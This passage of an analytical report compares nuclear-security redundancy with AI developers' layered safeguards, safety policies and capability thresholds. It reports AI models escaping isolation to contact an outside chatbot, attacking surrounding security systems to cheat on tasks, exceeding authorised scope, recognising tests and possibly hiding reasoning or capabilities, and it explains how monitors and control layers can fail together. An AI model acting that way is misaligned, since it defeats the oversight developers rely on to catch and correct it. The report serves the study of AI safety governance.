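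Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They credited constant training, leaders who gave safety priority, people checking each other's work, and a willingness to let junior staff act. For example, even a low-ranking sailor on a carrier can stop a landing if the deck looks unsafe.

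Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to tell skill from luck. Perrow didn't say how often accidents should happen, so a good record can't contradict his theory. A complex system can also be loosely coupled, which gives careful staff time to correct mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. It had been monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base, commanders could have mistaken the crash for a Soviet attack. He thought Perrow's theory explained such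 cases better, but he concluded that the military had performed with "more success than we should have reasonably expected", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

### Whether more guards mean more security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could reduce security in three ways. One of the new guards might be working for the attackers and could defeat the whole force from inside. Guards might shirk because they expected colleagues to do the work. Managers who felt safer might also take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

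Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses Sagan's comparison to aircraft engines to explain the shared flaw. An extra engine makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one engine, and each engine has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping and a one in ten million chance of a fatal fire on each flight. With two engines, the chance of a crash is about one in 830,000. With three it falls to one in 3.3 million, but with four it rises to one in 2.5 million.

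To model shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard stops an attack 75 per cent of the time and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had data on how quickly effectiveness falls. He showed the results if each extra guard instead lowers it by 15 or 5 per cent of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, 1 − (1 − e)^n, where e is each guard's effectiveness and n is the number of guards.

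| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% of current level | Each loses 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that a site should have two guards and that six would be no better than none. Bunn found this implausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. Under his milder assumptions, a site with six guards is much safer than a site with one.

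Bunn also thought having more guards could make each one more effective. Guards at some American power plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous when three attackers arrive, but one among 20 probably would not be. A larger force can also apply the two-person rule to its own most sensitive jobs. But Bunn added dangers that Sagan had not mentioned. A site in a hurry may make its existing guards work longer hours, or hire new ones with less training and weaker background checks.

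Ghaffarzadegan recounts several other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard counts as a backup in the engineering sense, because one guard may be unable to do the whole job alone. That objection weakens the comparison with engines, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a small guard force is enough.

Ghaffarzadegan then simulated a government that kept hiring guards until it felt secure. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching the target, because more infiltrators got in. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration worse. According to the version Ghaffarzadegan published in 2008, overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The model kept supervision capacity fixed as the number of guards grew, and this assumption explains much of the result.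 A government that hired supervisors along with the guards might avoid the decline.

The danger from insiders is real, though. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Bunn and Sagan later wrote together, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Guards have unusually good opportunities to steal, so the figure doesn't show that they are unusually dishonest.

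### Two failures at American nuclear sites

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The people who took the missiles out of storage, those who moved them and those who loaded them were all required to check, but none did so properly. A member of the bomber's crew checked only the side with the dummies. The plane stood overnight at Minot under ordinary guard, flew to Barksdale the next day, and stood there for hours before airmen noticed the nuclear warheads, which by then had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

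The error fits Sagan's account of shirking, since each group could assume that an earlier one had checked. Every group also expected dummies, and this shared belief undermined all the checks at once. The error fits Perrow's account less well, because the two kinds of warhead were easy to tell apart and the staff had plenty of time. Better discipline at any single step would have prevented the flight, much as the Berkeley researchers would have predicted. Safeguards in the warheads' design still made an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely, whatever the airmen believed.

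The Y-12 complex in Tennessee holds the main American store of highly enriched uranium. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences, reached the storage building and painted slogans on the wall. The Energy Department's inspector general found that the sensors had worked. But the guards were used to false alarms, they could not see the intruders on one camera because it had been broken for months, and officers who heard hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The fences, sensors and cameras all depended on guards responding quickly, and the first guard on the scene was slow to treat the activists as a threat.

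Adding guards at Y-12 would probably have made little difference while the guards distrusted the alarms. Repairing the camera and reducing the false alarms would have helped more. The activists never got inside the building, whose thick walls worked whether or not anyone was paying attention. They had not come to steal uranium, so their failure to enter is weak evidence of how long the walls would have delayed trained thieves with explosives.

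Bunn had suggested settling the argument over guard numbers with data from mock attacks, in which both sides carry harmless weapons. Such tests have found weaknesses, but they can also mislead. In 2004 the inspector general reported that two guards at Y-12 had seen the scenarios before a 2003 test. Bunn wanted people independent of the guard force to design the tests, which would make such cheating harder.

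### OpenAI's four layers

AI developers also use the term defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, stop dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring means watching for worrying behaviour so that someone can investigate or intervene.

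OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. The table follows a summary by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their everyday work | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Alignment, classifiers, investigation after the event |

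During research, OpenAI relies on more than alignment to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine and a barrier around the whole computing cluster. Before staff can use a model in their everyday work, it must pass tests of its behaviour and of how easy it is to monitor. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. After release, OpenAI must also deal with people who try to misuse the model, and it can compare activity across many accounts to find them.

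The shift makes sense, because a fully isolated model would be of little use to customers. But OpenAI's layers are never all at full strength at the same time, whereas a reactor keeps its containment building while it produces electricity. Once the model leaves isolation, its developer loses the layer that depends least on the model's good behaviour. Alignment therefore has to be much more reliable for internal use than for research, and OpenAI has to establish that it is before ending the isolation.

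In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected a failure of isolation. A model in training had exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

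OpenAI can now stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. Output from frontier models in research also stops if the control system breaks. The work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. For other alerts, staff may still have to judge whether the danger is real, as the guards at Y-12 did.

### AI layers that could fail together

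OpenAI's monitoring has three parts, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models check its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents examine the whole record. The reviewers and investigators are also AI models. If their training data and methods resemble those of the model they monitor, they may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. The reasoning a monitor reads can also mislead it, as happened to Anthropic's monitor with Mythos 5.

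This shared cause may come to affect more safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The same blind spot could then affect the parts of isolation that don't involve people, as well as monitoring. Using a monitor from another company would help somewhat, though rival developers train their models on much of the same text.

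Several checks also rely on the reasoning a model writes in ordinary language before it acts. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch. If training taught it to leave such plans out, reviewers and investigators would lose evidence, and its alignment test results could look better than they should. An automated grader could teach this by marking the model down for writing out bad plans, so OpenAI recommends that graders used in training should not see the reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Probes and records of the model's actions don't need readable reasoning, so they make better backups than another reader of the same text.

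Pressure inside the company can also weaken several safeguards at once. Managers who are behind schedule on a release could shorten the alignment tests, tolerate a noisy alarm and put off repairs to the sandbox in the same month. Reason would call these latent conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. The evaluators have their own managers and deadlines, but they depend on OpenAI for access.

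Perrow's warning about complexity applies here too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's engineers had not expected agents to turn a shared software service into a message board before the Hugging Face attack.

AI developers can measure shared failures better than reactor operators, who can't repeatedly melt a core to see which barriers hold. A developer can stage 1,000 forbidden actions and run two monitors on all of them. If each monitor misses 100 and their failures are independent, about ten actions should get past both. If 60 get past both, the second monitor has reduced the misses only from 100 to 60. The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of, and only if the model behaves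 in the test as it would in real use.

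## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

Extra safeguards cost money and slow down research, so AI developers don't apply all of them to every model. Their safety policies tie stricter safeguards to tests of what a model can do. Most of the commitments take an if-then form: if a model can do X (the capability threshold), the developer must have safeguards Y in place before taking a further step, such as training the model more, letting staff use it or releasing it.

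An if-then rule lets people who disagree about what future models will be able to do agree on a safeguard. Someone who doubts that any model will help build a biological weapon gives up nothing by promising tight security for one that can. The promise starts to constrain the developer when a model gets close to the capability threshold. The developer then has to decide whether the model has reached it, and what to do if the safeguard isn't ready.

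### Anthropic's levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

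From October 2024, the levels described sets of safeguards instead of models. The table shows the thresholds and safeguards in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it | ASL-3 for both security and deployment |
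| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources | Probably ASL-4 for both |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has made the risks from models with harmful aims acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

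The policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, though it did not claim that the model had done so. According to the model's system card, people who used it to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for people without it.

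Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, instead of only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the old requirement may have been unrealistic, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or making the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 also still left the details of ASL-4 safeguards to a future update, even though Anthropic had already reached ASL-3.

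Anthropic also judged its own compliance. In October 2024 it reported that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. No outside regulator was involved, though one might have reached the same conclusion about the risk.

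### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 capability threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It based its conclusion partly on asking its own staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. It replaces the series of levels with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. The policy still has capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer moves a model up to the next numbered standard. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

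Anthropic also changed its pledge to pause. Version 2.2 had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Test results often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not passed the laws it had hoped for, and one company could hardly meet the strictest security standards without government help. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's argument that if one laboratory pauses while its rivals continue, the world ends up less safe. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates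 AI models, told TIME magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

The argument about rivals has some force, since a careful developer that stops leaves the frontier to less careful ones. But every leading developer can claim to be the careful one, so a pledge with this exception binds nobody in a close race, when managers are under the most pressure to cut corners. OpenAI's policy has included a similar exception since April 2025. It allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

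Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a leading company can also make its rivals more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Safety policies have spread between developers, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that several of them share. If the policies spread through imitation, a weaker pledge could spread the same way.

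Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

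The roadmap's goals are easier to check than some of the old thresholds. In February Anthropic set itself a goal for January 2027: to find ways round its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed this work on 6 October. But a fixed deadline doesn't move when models improve faster than expected, whereas an if-then rule requires the safeguard to be ready whenever the capability arrives.

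### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could make a known route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The DeepMind entries below follow the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and their status comes from Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. The security levels use RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5.

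| Level | Trigger | Required safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | For example, enabling a novice to make a known biological weapon | Enough to "sufficiently minimise" the risk before release | Applied in biology since July 2025 and in cyber since February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | For example, attacking well-protected systems without human help | The same, but during development as well | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, both for cyber |
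| Google DeepMind, weapons | Enough help to people with low or moderate resources to add severe expected harm | Security of about SL2, and a safety case before release | Not reached |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough help with major cyberattacks to add severe expected harm | As for weapons | Not reached, but the model set off an early warning |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Substantially speeding up AI progress, or replacing whole research teams | Security of about SL3 for the first and SL4 for the second, and a safety case that also covers large-scale internal use | Not reached |

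Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, and the newer models may rate differently.

OpenAI's higher level, Critical, extends the safeguards to an earlier stage, because a Critical model could do severe harm before anyone outside the company used it. Google DeepMind mainly increases protection against theft. It requires the strongest protection for models that could automate AI research, because a thief could use such a model to build better ones.

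### Rating GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical for cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
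- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

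OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring might have stopped the requests that Astra didn't refuse. Inspired by the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none, though Astra may have held back because it recognised the trap.

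OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and released Astra but gave only a small group access to its full cyber abilities. But the framework gives no figure for a sufficient refusal rate. OpenAI tested the capability, chose the safeguards and decided that they were adequate.

Ratings based on real software are harder to dispute. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November, also with a Critical rating, it said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla, which makes the browser, classed all of them as high severity. Nobody can confirm a biological threshold in the same way, because that would mean making a weapon.

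### OpenAI's plan to replace its framework

The Hugging Face attack, the worst known incident, came from a model below Critical, OpenAI's top tier, during a test and before any release. Astra had no part in it, and no earlier model had a Critical rating. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A graded scheme fails in this way if it puts a hazard in too low a tier, or if the tier's safeguards don't cover the stage when the harm occurs.

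On 18 August OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to change the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The company had already extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. In May it had also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says explains how its practices fit new laws. In November the company was still rating models as High or Critical.

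### Comparing AI levels with biosafety levels

AI developers' safety policies resemble laboratory safety rules in some respects. Both can take account of the work being done as well as the hazard, and both let routine work continue under light rules while placing most of the burden on a few dangerous projects.

A laboratory assigns a safety level to its own work, but it starts from a manual written by public agencies that don't profit from the result. An AI developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests and sells the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders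 could not easily verify who was doing the assessments.

American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must accept government inspections, but METR examined Anthropic's AI research in the autumn of 2026 because the company invited it. Anthropic gave METR unpublished data and interviews with staff, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where Anthropic had removed something. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is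 a reasonable ground for keeping them from the public, but a government inspector could read them in confidence and, unlike METR, order changes.

People know less about a new AI model than about the pathogens that biosafety rules cover. Doctors had treated Ebola patients before anyone wrote the rules for handling the virus, and a frozen sample will be much the same next year. A new model has no such history, and it can become more capable after testing as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to better tools. Anthropic's 2025 policy tried to address this by requiring new tests after six months of such improvements. The biosafety manual could also describe equipment that people had used, because laboratories at its strictest level already existed when it appeared in 1984. Nobody has yet built the equivalent of those laboratories for the most capable AI models.

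### Tests that no longer separate models

A test helps measure a model's capability only while some models fail it. Once Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the test could not show how far Astra's abilities exceeded it, or whether the next model was more dangerous. OpenAI's replacement test covered only 20 security flaws, so each was worth five percentage points. Harder tests take experts months to write, and a new model may master them just as quickly.

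Safety tests can also make a model look safer than it is in use, if the model recognises the test and behaves more cautiously. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that this explained some of the improvement.

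A model that hides its abilities during a capability test would seem to be below a threshold it had crossed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Measuring a threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when AI doing the research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. No test can measure this directly, so METR compared how quickly the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies inside that range,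 so the data are compatible with Anthropic being well below or well past it.

The choice of baseline could also change the answer. An earlier wording of the threshold compared progress with the years from 2018 to 2024, while METR used the rate just before October 2025. If progress had already sped up by then, it would have reached double the older baseline sooner. On the other hand, METR thinks AI caused most, but not necessarily all, of the acceleration. If AI accounted for two-thirds of the extra speed, it alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.6.

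Staff opinion is an even rougher guide. Employees estimated, on average, that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress had only about doubled. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, or they may finish their own tasks faster and then wait for experiments to run.

Anthropic's August report covered the models the company had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the threshold looked already crossed.

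Five days later Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A system card dated the day before the filing says that the newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. But deciding whether the threshold had been met now depended on a forecast, so two careful readers of the same evidence could date the crossing months apart. Declaring it early was the cautious choice, because waiting for proof would have meant applying safeguards after the acceleration had happened.

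### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Biological thresholds depend on whether a model helps a person do something, and exam scores may be a poor guide to that. In 2025 Götting and colleagues gave expert virologists practical questions from their own specialities in the *Virology Capabilities Test*. The experts, who could use the internet, scored 22.1 per cent on average, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. That result may not mean that a novice with o3 could do a virologist's work.

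Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use leading AI models or to rely on the internet without them. Both groups did practical tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but they did not work on a dangerous virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

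| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The percentages in the first row represent four of 77 people and five of 76. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish.

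The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous help. So few people completed the workflow that the AI group would have needed about 13 successes instead of four for the difference to be statistically significant. A threefold increase could therefore have gone undetected. The participants also differed from likely attackers, who might have more training, time and motivation.

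Anthropic and OpenAI had already applied their stricter biological safeguards by July 2025. The trial suggests that they may have acted before their models gave novices much practical help. Acting early is consistent with a rule that requires safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out the danger. Unnecessary safeguards waste some money and make models refuse some legitimate requests, but people could die if a developer misses a real danger. Delay is a more serious problem, because the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had already replaced the models in the trial. A developer that releases a new model every two or three months can't wait for a laboratory trial of each one, but it could use occasional trials to check how well its quick tests predict real performance and adjust the thresholds accordingly.

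### When the safeguards were not ready

OpenAI's record in 2026 gives the best evidence of what a developer does when its safeguards fall short.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Model runs on its research computers that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet | Staff cleared each kind of work separately |
| After the July attack | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on models meant for release | Training resumed under stricter controls |
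| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Work resumed as it met the rules |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | The run restarted |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI added network blocks |
| Late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI still described the model as held back on 18 November |

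Only the pause of 7 August clearly followed from a capability threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says it may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory delaying a model specifically over cyber risk. Incidents caused the July and September pauses. GPT-6.1 Astra failed internal tests because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model's behaviour can therefore make it too risky to release even if it crosses no new capability threshold.

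OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work without a legal requirement, even while competitors continue. But they lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI still released Astra in September. Pausing for two years to build a safeguard would be a much harder test. OpenAI also decided itself when each pause could end.

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had already broken into several outside organisations, so the claim is hard to accept as it stands. In November it too announced a delay, of six weeks, in developing its new models, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

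### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI has no level above Critical, so its framework would put Astra at the same level as a successor ten times better at hacking. A capability test doesn't show whether the safeguards for either model are good enough. Developers are therefore turning to safety cases, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes are already common in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case can rest on what a model can't do, on strong containment, or on evidence that the model behaves well.

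OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026 and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Anthropic's August report has a similar structure. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want, has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of how they behave.

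Anthropic says that each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Its stronger conclusion comes from combining all four and, as with layers of protection, depends on their independence. If each had a 30 per cent chance of being misleading, for unrelated reasons, all four would mislead less than 1 per cent of the time. If models that recognise tests could undermine all four, the chance might be closer to 30 per cent. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is useful for catching errors but is hardly independent evidence about whether Claude can be trusted.

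A safety case gives critics particular claims to challenge, whereas a bare statement that a model is below a threshold gives them much less to examine. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but they list open questions about how to write them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want developers to rethink their approach and draw more on established safety engineering.

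In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for over 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and left many hazards unassessed. AI developers preparing a release have a similar reason to look for arguments that their model is safe. A reviewer who gains nothing from the release would be more likely to look for hazards the developers missed, but would need the power to send the case back.

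## Laws and proposals that would bind every AI developer

An AI developer with a voluntary policy sets its own level of protection, checks it and decides whether to proceed, and nobody outside the company can reject its safety case. By contrast, an American laboratory must be registered with the government before it can hold the Ebola virus, and a power company needs a licence to start a reactor. In both cases a public body sets the level of protection, sends inspectors to check it and can refuse permission.

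Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Caution also puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals are less careful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A law that stopped every developer at the same point would remove much of that disadvantage.

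### What brings a developer under a law

Legislators mostly use four kinds of trigger to decide which models or companies a law covers, and each is only a rough guide to danger.

| Trigger | Example | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations, in the EU AI Act | Ability that comes from better methods or from longer reasoning in use |
| Revenue | More than $500 million a year, in California and New York | Developers with rich investors and few sales |
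| Type of use | Hiring, credit and policing, in the EU AI Act | General models that people can put to almost any use |
| Size of possible harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in California | Harms that nobody has foreseen, and small harms that add up |

Computation is popular because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is

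C = 6 × N × D

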